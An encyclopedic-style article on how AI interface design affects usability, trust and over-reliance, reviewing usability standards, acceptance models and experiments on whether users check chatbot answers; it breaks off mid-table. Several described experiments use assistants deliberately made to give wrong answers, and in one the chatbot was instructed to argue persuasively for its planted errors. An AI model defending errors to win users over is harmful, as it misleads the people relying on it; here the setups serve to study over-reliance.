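# Trade-offs among usability, usefulness and trust in the design of AI interfaces

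## What usability, usefulness, trust and reliance mean

An AI interface is the part of an AI system that people see and operate. It may be the chat window of an assistant such as ChatGPT, a written answer above a page of search results, a risk score on a doctor's screen, or a panel where a software agent lists the emails it is about to send. Designers decide how an answer looks, how confident its wording is, whether sources appear beside it, and how many clicks it takes to use it. Those decisions change what people do with the system even when the trained program that produces the answers stays the same.

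Most designers want an interface that is easy and quick to use, that helps with the task, and that people trust. They also want users to notice when the system is wrong and to keep thinking for themselves. These aims can conflict. A doctor who can accept a suggested diagnosis with one click saves time when the suggestion is correct, but has less chance to catch an incorrect one. A warning on each answer might make people more careful, or it might discourage them from using a system that is usually right. The central problem is over-reliance, in which people accept wrong answers because the interface makes them easy to accept and hard to check.

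Ergonomics, information systems research, the study of cockpit and factory automation, and other fields have worked on parts of this problem, each with its own vocabulary. When someone reports that users "trust" a chatbot, the claim may be that users feel good about it, that they act on what it tells them, or that they would be right to act on it. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

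### Usability and its three parts

The usual definition of usability comes from *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) better known as ISO 9241-11. It defines usability as the extent to which particular users can reach particular goals, in a particular setting, with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. Effectiveness is the accuracy and completeness of what users achieve. Efficiency compares the results with the resources used, such as time, effort and money. Satisfaction is how well users' physical, mental and emotional responses to using the system match their needs and expectations. ISO reviewed the standard in 2023 and kept it in force.

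On this definition, usability is an outcome of use and depends on who is using the product and for what task. A chatbot may be highly usable for a programmer who wants a short script and can run it to see if it works. The same chatbot may work badly for a patient who asks whether two medicines are safe together and has no similar way to check the answer.

ISO also notes that usability covers more than "ease-of-use", which here means how little effort users think a system takes to operate. An AI assistant that returns the wrong drug dose in one second is easy to use, but it is less usable in ISO's sense for a patient who follows the answer, because effectiveness includes accuracy. Over-reliance therefore counts against usability. A design team that records only speed and satisfaction will miss it, and the user may miss it too, because ISO's definition of a use error allows for errors that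 users never become aware of.

In 2000, Frøkjær, Hertzum and Hornbæk examined whether a team could measure one part of usability and infer the rest. They used data from one experiment and a selection of papers from CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction. According to Hornbæk and Law's *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures* (2007), the earlier researchers found no correlation among the three parts and advised others to measure all of them.

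Hornbæk and Law then repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They requested the raw data from 386 published studies and obtained usable sets from 73. The correlation was .247 between effectiveness and efficiency, .196 between efficiency and satisfaction, and .164 between effectiveness and satisfaction, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so satisfaction accounted for less than 3% of the variation in effectiveness.

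The relation was weak, but interfaces that did well on one measure tended to do well on the others. Each pair of measures correlated positively in more than 80% of the studies. In the studies that recorded a preference, people made errors at a rate of about 13% with the interface they preferred and 18% with the other.

In their meta-analysis, Hornbæk and Law separated errors along the way, such as a wrong menu choice that the user has to undo, from errors in the finished result. Errors along the way correlated with efficiency at .441, because undoing them takes time. For errors in the finished result, the correlation was only .155. A wrong answer that a user accepts from an AI system is an error in the finished result. It takes no extra time when it happens and leaves nothing to undo, so measuring task time will not reveal it. Asking users may not help either. In the six studies that compared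 how well people thought they had done with their actual performance, the average correlation was .22, which Hornbæk and Law could not distinguish from zero.

Other research suggests that the parts of usability are more closely connected. In *Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (2009), Sauro and Lewis used factor analyses, which look for a shared cause behind several measures, and found evidence of a single quality of general usability with an objective and a subjective side. Their data came from industrial usability tests, and the correlations were strong when they compared measures task by task, according to the handbook chapter *Usability and User Experience Design and Evaluation* (2021). The disagreement probably comes partly from differences in what researchers measured. Hornbæk and Law had already suggested that simple, uniform measures and a satisfaction question after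 each task would produce higher correlations than the mixed measures of published research. In their own data, the connection disappeared in the handful of studies that graded the quality of a result or had an expert assess it. Much of what people now ask of AI, such as a summary, a plan or a piece of code, needs the same kind of grading, so satisfaction scores are a poor substitute for checking the work.

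### Usefulness and the decision to use a system

Usefulness is how much a system improves the result of the user's task. It is different from ease of use. A statistics package may take weeks to learn and still be worth the time, while a pleasant app that takes no effort to use may not improve the result at all. Perceived usefulness is the user's own judgment of the improvement.

Fred Davis developed the technology acceptance model in a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *A Technology Acceptance Model for Empirically Testing New End-User Information Systems* (1985), to explain which features of a workplace computer system lead people to take it up. In the model, features affect uptake through two beliefs, perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use. *Technology Acceptance Model*, a later account, defines perceived usefulness as the degree to which a person believes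 that a system would improve their job performance, and perceived ease of use as the degree to which they believe that using it would be "free of effort".

In *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, Davis (1989) reported two studies of how perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use relate to system use. Perceived ease of use correlated with current use at .45 in one study and with expected future use at .59 in the other. Perceived usefulness had a significantly stronger correlation in both. The regression results suggested that ease of use may increase use mainly by making people see the system as more useful. For an AI product, this means that an easier interface can raise users' opinion of the answers even when the answers have not changed.

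The technology acceptance model predicts whether people will use a system, but it doesn't assess whether that use is wise. Davis asked people what they believed about a system, how much they used it and how much they expected to use it, all of which they could answer without checking its work. If a tax assistant completes a return in a minute but misses a deduction, a user who never hears of the deduction will rate the assistant as easy to use and useful and will use it again next year, as the model would predict. Researchers in Davis's own field worried about this problem early on. *Understanding User Evaluations of Information Systems*, published in *Management Science*, describes how researchers used people's ratings of a system in place of objective measures of its success, which were very hard to obtain, and calls the evidence for doing so surprisingly weak.

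### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Research on trust in AI interfaces grew out of research on automation such as autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, which later work on AI still takes as its starting point, opens with two opposite kinds of failure. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when their automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course and ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

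Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of "uncertainty and vulnerability". Both conditions are necessary. Nobody needs to trust a pocket calculator to add 2 and 2, since they already know the answer, and trust hardly matters when a failure would do no harm. Other scholars had defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone, or as actually being vulnerable. Lee and See distinguish these definitions from their own using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs about a system give rise to an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this model, trust is the attitude, and reliance is the behaviour of accepting the system's output or acting on it.

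Circumstances often keep people from relying on a system they trust. An operator may trust an automated controller and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Circumstances can also lead people to rely on a system they distrust. For example, an insurance clerk may distrust the office's AI summaries after seeing them leave out important details. But reading a full file takes twenty minutes and the clerk's employer allows only four for each claim, so the clerk decides every claim from the summary.

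Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI advice, note that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it highly. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, list saving time and reducing workload among the influences on reliance apart from trust. They also describe over-reliance as the behavioural consequence of excessive trust, and as typically unintentional. The clerk doesn't fit that description well, because the clerk knows the summaries are unreliable and uses them anyway, since checking whether they are right takes time and effort. A trust survey in that office would suggest that over-reliance was no danger, and a campaign to make staff more sceptical would change little.

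Trustworthiness is how far a system deserves trust, given how it performs. Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. They add two properties that calibration doesn't capture. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. It is poor when a large drop in performance produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity is whether people attach their trust to particular functions or to the system as a whole. If a chatbot translates letters well but invents legal citations, someone who trusts it moderately for both has about the right amount of trust on average, but too little for the letters and too much for the citations.

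A designer can raise people's trust in a system without making it more trustworthy, for instance by making its answers sound more confident. This helps people who had been rejecting a good system but harms people who were already too trusting.

User autonomy is the user's ability to form their own views, make their own decisions and act on them competently. It can shrink even when every output the user accepts is correct. For example, someone who lets an assistant draft all their letters may lose the ability to write one alone.

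### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

Reliance is behaviour, so researchers can count it. They need a set of outputs whose correctness they know and a record of which ones users accepted. The two failures then have simple formulas:

over-reliance = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs

under-reliance = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

*Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft synthesis of research on generative AI by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, uses the same four possibilities (right or wrong output, accepted or rejected). It measures success as the percentage of correct outputs that users accept and the percentage of incorrect outputs that they reject. Subtracting these from 100% gives the rates of under-reliance and over-reliance, respectively. The two rates need separate denominators because a single acceptance rate doesn't show whether the accepted outputs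 were correct. Someone who accepts everything has 0% under-reliance and 100% over-reliance, and someone who rejects everything has the reverse.

Suppose an AI system answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. A company tries two interfaces for it. With design A, users accept all 80 right answers and 15 of the wrong ones. With design B, they accept 70 right answers and 5 wrong ones. When users reject an answer, they answer the question themselves and are right half the time.

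| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 80 | 70 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Answers rejected | 5 | 25 |
| Rejected questions that users then get right | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Final correct answers | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| Over-reliance | 75% | 25% |
| Under-reliance | 0% | 12.5% |

Both designs end at 82.5 correct answers, so final accuracy alone doesn't distinguish them. But users of design A let through 15 of the AI's mistakes and make 2.5 of their own, while users of design B let through 5 and make 12.5. This difference matters if the AI's mistakes are worse than human ones, or if the same mistake reaches thousands of people at once. Design B also takes more effort, because its users work through 25 questions themselves, compared with 5 in design A.

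The tie depends on how good users are without help. If they get a share *q* of the questions right when they reject the model's answer, design A ends with 80 + 5*q* correct answers and design B with 70 + 25*q*. These totals are equal at *q* = 0.5. Experts who get 80% of those questions right would score 84 under A and 90 under B, while novices who get 30% right would score 81.5 under A and 77.5 under B. An interface that makes people more sceptical can therefore help experts and hurt novices, even with the same model and questions.

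The lowest possible over-reliance is therefore not always the best target. Passi and colleagues take up Fok and Weld's distinction between grading reliance by its outcome and grading it by its strategy. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time, it is sensible for the person to defer to the AI when unsure. If the AI then turns out to be wrong, an outcome-based measure still counts the decision as over-reliance. The formulas above are outcome-based. They measure how many of the AI's mistakes users accepted, and a high figure does not prove that any particular user was foolish to accept one.

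Another limitation of the over-reliance rate is that it includes mistakes users would have made anyway. If a person and the AI independently reach the same wrong answer, the person is counted as accepting a wrong output even though the AI changed nothing. To separate these cases, many experimenters ask people to answer first, then show them the AI's advice and let them revise. Raees and Papangelis found this procedure in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. It isolates the AI's influence better, but it also makes people think before they see the advice. Designers deliberately create a similar effect with cognitive forcing functions, which are steps that make users reason before they accept an answer. Over-reliance rates from such experiments may therefore be lower than the same people would show with an ordinary chatbot that answers at once.

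Definitions of over-reliance also vary. In an appendix, Raees and Papangelis give a formula that counts only correct first answers that people changed to wrong ones because of the AI, and divides that count by the number of cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed. A result of 30% on this formula therefore means something different from 30% on the one above. The participants also differ from many real users, since 20 of the 22 experiments recruited novices, mostly crowd workers, who have little stake in the outcome.

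Both formulas assume that an output is either right or wrong. That suits a yes-or-no diagnosis, but a three-page report may be accurate apart from one invented figure, and advice about whether to leave a job may have no agreed correct answer. Researchers can split a report into separate claims and score each one, though this takes more work. Over-reliance on personal advice is harder to detect, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, and it may matter more.

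### A test for a trade-off

People often assert that there is a trade-off between ease and caution, or between friendliness and accuracy. Showing this requires an experiment that keeps the model constant, randomly assigns people to different interfaces, and measures both outcomes. Random assignment keeps the groups from differing systematically in skill or attitude. The experiment has found a trade-off if changing the interface improves one outcome and worsens the other, but not if only one outcome changes or both improve.

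By this test, designs A and B involve a trade-off between over-reliance and under-reliance, because moving from A to B lowers over-reliance by 50 percentage points but raises under-reliance by 12.5. There is also a trade-off between over-reliance and effort, because users of B have 20 more questions to work out. There is no trade-off between over-reliance and final accuracy, because accuracy does not change.

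The model has to stay constant when comparing interfaces because a better model changes the counts by itself. Suppose the company replaces its system with one that makes 5 errors in 100 answers, and users respond by accepting every answer. Over-reliance rises from 75% to 100%, but the number of wrong answers accepted falls from 15 to 5. Comparing the old product with the new one would not show how much of the change came from the interface.

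In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) gave 57 people a health question to research with a search chatbot. Each person used one of two versions, which differed in the warmth and formality of their writing. The researchers recorded whether people opened the chatbot's sources, how far they relied on it and how much they trusted it. Because they measured several outcomes in the same people, they could have seen one improve at another's expense. But an experiment with 57 people in two groups can easily miss a modest effect, so a finding of no difference is weak evidence that there is no trade-off.

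People often mistake a correlation across users for a trade-off. Suppose a survey finds that the users who trust a chatbot most check its answers least. Trust may have made them careless. But they may also be asking easier questions, which the chatbot answers reliably enough that checking wastes time, or they may know the subject well enough to spot errors at a glance. We can't tell from the survey what would happen if a designer changed the interface to lower everyone's trust.

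Two qualities can be positively correlated across users even when a design has to trade one for the other. In Hornbæk and Law's data, faster work went with fewer errors, plausibly because capable people are both quick and accurate. But if an interface pushed all those users to answer in half the time, each could make more errors, while the quick ones still made fewer than the slow ones.

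## Easy, fast answers and the effort of checking them

Someone who uses a search engine to find out whether a medicine is safe in pregnancy usually opens a few pages and reads parts of them. This takes time, but it shows the reader who wrote the advice and whether the pages agree. A chatbot answers the same question in a paragraph, so the user no longer has to read the pages and doesn't learn either of these things.

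The argument that this makes over-reliance more likely has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A direct answer lowers the effort of asking.
2. It does not lower the effort of checking.
3. People check an answer only when checking seems worth the effort.
4. So people check easy answers less often.

Easier asking doesn't by itself explain why people would check less. If checking takes as much effort and is worth as much as before, they should check as often as before. But direct answers also make checking a separate task. People using a search engine do some checking along the way, because they have to look at sources to find the answer. With a direct answer, they can skip the sources. A system that keeps giving fluent, correct answers also gives people reason to expect that the next one will be right, which makes checking seem less worthwhile.

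### When a check is worth its cost

The premise that people check only when it seems worth the effort becomes more precise as a rule:

check only if (1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the user's estimate of the chance that the answer is right, and *d* is the chance that a check would catch an error if there is one. *L* is the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and *c* is the checking cost, the time and effort of finding out whether the answer is right, converted into money. The left side is the average loss that a check would prevent.

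Suppose a shop owner asks an AI assistant which customs code to put on a parcel. A wrong code would cost $50 in return postage. Looking the code up takes five minutes, which the owner values at $1.50, and would catch a mistake 80% of the time. If the owner thinks the assistant is right 95% of the time, checking saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $50 = $2.00, which is more than the $1.50 it costs. If the owner puts the assistant's accuracy at 98%, checking saves only 0.02 × 0.8 × $50 = $0.80. Checking is worthwhile only if the owner thinks the assistant is right less than 96.25% of the time.

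The table shows what happens over 1,000 parcels, including a case in which the owner thinks the assistant is better than it is.

| | Believes 95%, actually 95% | Believes 98%, actually 98% | Believes 98%, actually 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the owner check? | Yes | No | No |
| Errors the assistant makes | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Errors that get through | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Cost of checking | $1,500 | $0 | $0 |
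| Cost of errors | $500 | $1,000 | $2,500 |
| Total cost | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,500 |

When the assistant improves from 95% to 98%, twice as many errors get through because the owner stops checking. The total cost still halves, so the owner is better off even though over-reliance is now 100%. The owner loses out only in the last column, where overestimating the assistant leads to $500 of avoidable cost.

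The table counts only the owner's losses. If a wrong code also delays a customer's medicine, *L* leaves out the customer's loss, so the owner will check less than the customer would want.

An interface can affect several of these quantities. Confident wording may raise *p*. A link to the right line of the official customs table might cut *c* to $0.50, which would give the owner reason to check even at 98%. People don't do this sum in their heads, but experiments can test whether they check more often when checking gets easier or errors get more expensive.

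### Making errors easier to see

On a rival account, over-reliance comes from mental shortcuts that people can do little about. If so, changing how much effort checking takes should make little difference. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested the two accounts against each other in five studies with 731 online workers.

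The workers had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. Some workers saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's path as an explanation, either highlighted on the maze or written as a list of turns. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it would find the error.

People given only the suggestion accepted more wrong exits in 25-by-25 mazes than in 10-by-10 mazes, which are quicker to solve unaided. The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in 50-by-50 mazes but made no difference in the 10-by-10 mazes, where it saved little work. The researchers had also expected it to help in the 25-by-25 mazes, but found no clear effect.

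The written directions described the same kind of path as the highlighting, but the reader had to trace them through the maze turn by turn. In both medium and large mazes, people given written directions accepted more wrong exits than people shown the highlighted path. In a further comparison, written directions were no better than no explanation. The effort needed to use an explanation therefore seems to matter more than its content. The easiest explanation to use showed the path in blue where it crossed a wall, and over-reliance fell to 0%, although only 15 people saw it.

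In another of the studies, which used large mazes, 114 people earned one cent for each correct exit in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong exits when the bonus was higher. For someone who expected the AI to be wrong one time in five, a check that never failed was worth 10 cents at the high bonus and 0.2 cents at the low one. At the study's basic pay of $4 for 20 minutes, people earned those amounts in 30 seconds and less than one second. Highlighting the path still had a larger estimated effect than raising the bonus fiftyfold (2.47 against 0.93 on the scale of the statistical models).

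Vasconcelos and colleagues also measured how much people valued explanations. In the last study, 76 workers chose repeatedly between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation as well for fewer credits. They gave up about 17 more credits to see the path highlighted in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for highlighting than for written directions.

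These results count against the idea that over-reliance is simply how people think. But a maze suits checking unusually well, because anyone can see that a path through a wall is wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that real AI systems don't supply such perfect explanations, and that their low-stakes puzzle may not represent medicine or law. In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Vasconcelos noted that developers have few kinds of explanation that take much less work to verify than doing the task.

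### AI search compared with ordinary search

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments that compared these effects in a more familiar task. They studied search tools that run on a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT. In the first, 90 online workers imagined that they ran a delivery service and chose between pairs of SUVs. The better vehicle was the one with more cargo space for its length, so each of the five questions had a correct answer. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to a search engine that returned links or to an AI tool that replied in sentences without links.

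People using the AI tool averaged 1.6 minutes per question, compared with 3.4 minutes for people using the search engine. They also rated the experience higher, at 4.41 out of 5 against 3.10. On the first four questions the two groups were about equally accurate, at 95% and 92%. The fifth question involved the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, for which the AI model tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. On that question, 93% of the search group and 47% of the AI group chose correctly. Yet the two groups rated their results as equally reliable.

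The records of what people typed show how this happened. Of the 51 people in the AI group, 27 ended up with a wrong answer from the tool, and all 27 chose the wrong vehicle, an over-reliance rate of 100%. The tool had given the right answer to the 24 who chose correctly, so they had not caught an error. Some of them had put the question in their own words. Eleven people sent four or more queries, and all of them got accurate replies. Most of those whom the tool misled with a single query had copied the whole question into the box, which took the least effort.

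The workers received a flat $4, so a wrong choice cost them no money, and under the checking rule we would expect little checking. The search group had no bonus for accuracy either, but its members did well because they had to look up the measurements to answer at all. This fits the idea that ordinary search includes some checking without extra effort. But the experiment changed the information as well as the interface. The model had a wrong figure that most of the web pages did not have, so we can't attribute the whole gap of 46 percentage points to the ease of the direct answer.

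The second experiment, with 120 people, varied only how the AI tool displayed its replies. The same query always returned the same text. One group saw plain text. For another, the tool coloured measurements red when the model had given the number a probability of 50% or less, and green otherwise. The third group saw only the red marks. Accuracy was high in all three groups on the two easy questions. On the third question, where the first reply was likely to contain an error, accuracy was 26% with plain text, 58% with both colours and 53% with red alone.

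The colours worked by prompting people to follow up. Among those who had asked the tool outright to compare the two vehicles, only 2 of 19 in the plain-text group sent a meaningful follow-up on either of the last two questions. In the colour groups, 5 of 24 did so on the second question, when the answer was right, and 15 of 31 on the third, so about half still did not follow up on the third. In terms of the rule, a red mark lowers *p* only for the figure it marks, so people focus their effort where an error is most likely. A general warning that AI makes mistakes would not show them where to look.

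Spatharioti and colleagues found no significant loss in users' ratings of the experience, which averaged 4.2 with plain text, 3.9 with red alone and 3.7 with both colours. The drop to 3.7 was close to significant, as a difference that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. With around 40 people in each group, the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest loss of satisfaction. The extra queries also took some time.

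The study's design gave the colour coding a good chance of working. The researchers had arranged for the tool to assign low probabilities to its wrong numbers. On the last question, they also gave it the true measurements for every query after the first, so a second query took little effort and was very likely to correct an error. In ordinary use, a model may assign a high probability to a wrong number, which the same scheme would colour green.

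### People who could check and did not

Spatharioti and colleagues ran both experiments in the spring of 2023, with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the older GPT-3. Chatbots now search the web, link to pages and answer many more questions correctly. Two experiments published in 2026 used newer models and gave participants easy ways to check the answers.

In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Bassignana and colleagues (2026) gave 917 people nine questions about the Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the loss of the *Titan* submersible. Everyone could watch short online videos that contained the answers, and some could also use an assistant running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which can process video. The assistant was helpful throughout for some of these people, but for the rest it gave plausible wrong answers in the third round after being helpful in the first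 two.

On average, access to AI made people about 10% faster with videos under a minute long and 25% faster with videos of one to five minutes. When people had not watched the part of the video that contained the answer, the helpful assistant raised their accuracy by 27 to 35 percentage points compared with having no AI.

When the assistant gave wrong answers, people were right only about 20% of the time if they answered without watching the relevant part of the video. They answered this way 45% of the time for the short videos and 60% for the long ones. When they had watched the relevant part, their accuracy was only 5 to 9 points below that of people without AI. People chose what to watch, so those who watched the relevant part may have differed from those who didn't. But the researchers assigned the deceptive assistant at random, so the overall drop in accuracy isn't explained by who received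 it. People rated their confidence at about 4.5 out of 5 with or without AI, even though their accuracy differed.

Checking a short video took less than a minute, but many people still didn't do it. People skipped the check more often when the video was long, which is consistent with the checking rule. Between the first and third rounds, the share of answers that people took straight from the assistant rose by 15 percentage points for short videos and 17 for long ones. This rise is consistent with each good answer raising people's estimate of *p*, but tiredness could also explain it.

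Some people did become suspicious. With short videos, people asked the assistant and then watched the relevant part for 7.9% of answers when the assistant was helpful and 15.7% when it was deceptive. People with the deceptive assistant also took slightly longer on these videos than people with no AI, so they lost the time saving. However, Møller and colleagues made the assistant wrong in more than 90% of its final replies, after two rounds in which it was reliable. An everyday assistant is wrong only occasionally, which gives users less reason to become suspicious.

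The other experiment recorded which web pages people opened. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the page. The chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, searched the web and linked to its sources. Its first answer was right on three questions and wrong on the other three. A button next to the answer opened a page of Google results.

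Of the 199 people, 82 opened at least one page other than an AI source on every question, 54 did so on some questions, and 63 never did. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether people looked elsewhere. This is understandable, since they couldn't know before looking whether an answer was right, and nothing on the page marked the doubtful ones.

People were more likely to open outside pages if they had little trust in chatbots or thought the question was hard for one. Both amount to a low *p*, so the direction fits the rule. But someone who weighed up each answer separately would probably check some and accept others, and nearly three-quarters of these people checked either every answer or none. For them, checking looks more like a habit. However, the questions were similar and little depended on them, so people had little reason to treat them differently. Yazan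 and colleagues also measured trust at the end of the session, so some people may have trusted chatbots less because they had just caught one making mistakes.

People who checked answers by opening more ordinary web pages were no more accurate. The researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict, such as which animals other than primates were first shown to recognise themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, in a 2001 study, but many pages credit Asian elephants, from a better-known 2006 study. On a question like this *d* is low, because a quick search may turn up a page that repeats the error. People who tended to consult a second AI source were more accurate overall. But the same person did no better on questions where they used such sources more than usual, so the kind of person who seeks a second opinion may be more accurate anyway.

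The sample probably overstates how often people check answers. Participants had to install a browser extension that recorded the pages they visited, and most people who saw this requirement dropped out. Those who stayed knew the researchers could see whether they had looked anything up.

### What over-reliance looks like on screen

If some people check everything and others nothing, the same interface will suit one group better than the other. A system that could recognise over-reliance while someone worked could offer help only when needed. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of over-reliance in the mouse and keyboard records of 77 people.

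The participants ranked objects by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. They had 15 minutes for each task and access to a chatbot in which the researchers had planted errors. For the summary and the trip, the researchers measured over-reliance by how many of the errors remained in the finished work. For the survival task, they compared the ranking each person made with the chatbot's help to the one that person made without it.

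In the trip-planning task, people who relied too much on the chatbot often copied and pasted five or six times a minute, moving whole paragraphs without editing them. Those with low over-reliance pasted one to three times and sometimes changed the text before or after. They also tended to read the task before doing anything else. In the ranking task, people with low over-reliance read the chatbot's answer and then ranked the objects themselves, while those with high over-reliance went back to the chatbot for one object after another. In the summary task, people with low over-reliance carefully edited particular sentences, while those with high over-reliance scrolled quickly and then made one long copy or paste.

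The last pattern appeared in only nine people, all in the ranking task. They paused, apparently doubted the answer, and typed a follow-up question to the chatbot. One participant who had disagreed with it reported that after a discussion "it convinced me". The researchers had instructed the model to defend its errors with plausible reasons, so this effort to check the answer had almost no chance of exposing the error. Yazan and colleagues likewise found that participants who trusted chatbots more were more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions and less likely to look elsewhere. In Spatharioti and colleagues' second experiment, asking the same tool again did work, but only because the researchers had since given it the correct measurements.

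Liu and colleagues caution that these are correlations and that they have too little data to predict over-reliance in individual users. Most of the patterns appeared in only one of the three tasks, and the short time limit may have caused some of the hurried copying. Copying correct text is also sensible, so a warning shown whenever someone pasted a paragraph would often interrupt people who had done nothing wrong.

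### Chat and dashboards in complex decisions

The argument about ease also depends on direct answers being easier to get. They are when one question covers the whole decision, as with the two SUVs. But a factory manager comparing machines, orders and delivery dates may need many separate replies and have to keep them all in mind.

In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) compared an AI chat interface with a dashboard, a screen that displays charts and tables together. They assigned each of 134 industrial decision-makers to one of the two for three manufacturing tasks. Each successive task required people to find and combine more pieces of information.

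Overall, people who used chat reported a lower mental workload and finished the less demanding tasks faster. Both advantages shrank as the tasks became more complex. Neither interface had a consistent advantage in accuracy. When asked how willing they were to rely on the system for later decisions, users did not prefer chat as the sole basis.

The chat group was not more willing to depend on the system, which counts against the simplest version of the argument, that less effort leads directly to more reliance. This doesn't show that the managers would have caught a wrong answer, because the researchers measured what people said they would do, not how many wrong answers they accepted. Møller and colleagues' participants also had the original videos in front of them, and many accepted false answers without watching them.

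The managers may also have been more cautious because they make such decisions for a living, unlike crowd workers choosing an imaginary delivery van. Figliè and colleagues suggest that dashboards remain useful for complex decisions partly because the charts stay in view and people can inspect them. They recommend combining chat for asking questions with a graphical overview for seeing the evidence. A manager who asks which machine is causing the delays could then compare the reply with the chart beside it, without starting a second search.

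## Explanations, sources and statements of confidence

Chatbots more often support their replies with explanations, sources or statements of confidence than with a chart that the user can compare with the reply. If a gardener asks when to prune a plum tree and the reply is "in summer", the interface can add a reason (winter cuts let in a fungal disease), a source (a link to a gardening society's page) or a statement of confidence ("I'm fairly sure"). Any of these could help the gardener judge whether the reply is right, but they could also make a wrong reply more convincing, because a language model can produce all three for a false statement too.

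We can separate the two effects by comparing how often people accept right and wrong answers:

discrimination = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

Someone who accepts every answer scores 0, and someone who accepts all the right answers and none of the wrong ones scores 100. Designs A and B from the earlier example score 25 and 62.5. If a display raises the shares of right and wrong answers that people accept by the same amount, the score stays the same. The display has reassured people into accepting more answers without making them better at choosing among them.

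### Explanations when the AI is no better than its users

In early experiments, people who saw an explanation of an AI's recommendation often made more accurate decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out a weakness in this evidence. In the experiments they reviewed, the AI alone was more accurate than people, whether they worked alone or with its help. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, for example, they got 51% right unaided and 75% with help from an AI that scored 87% by itself. With an AI that good, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them identify wrong recommendations.

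Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. Everyone with AI help saw a recommendation and the AI's confidence in it. Some also saw an explanation, such as highlighted phrases in a review or a short argument for an answer.

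On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw an explanation scored 88%. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the book reviews or the logic questions either. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see its mistakes for themselves and learned to rely on it less.

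The researchers also added an argument for the second-choice answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended. But rejecting a wrong recommendation only helps people who can then find the right answer, and final accuracy did not rise significantly.

### Reasons and links in one experiment

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and sources together in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 online participants eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a reply from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. Some replies contained only the answer, and others added a paragraph of reasons, three links, or both. ChatGPT wrote the reasons for both right and wrong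 answers, and the links came from the AI search engine Perplexity.

The last two columns of the table are calculated from the results. They show how often people would end up with the right answer if Theta were right 50% of the time, as in the experiment, or 90% of the time, assuming that people still accepted right and wrong answers at the measured rates.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (points) | Final accuracy, AI right 50% | Final accuracy, AI right 90% |
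|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 | 52.6% | 69.2% |
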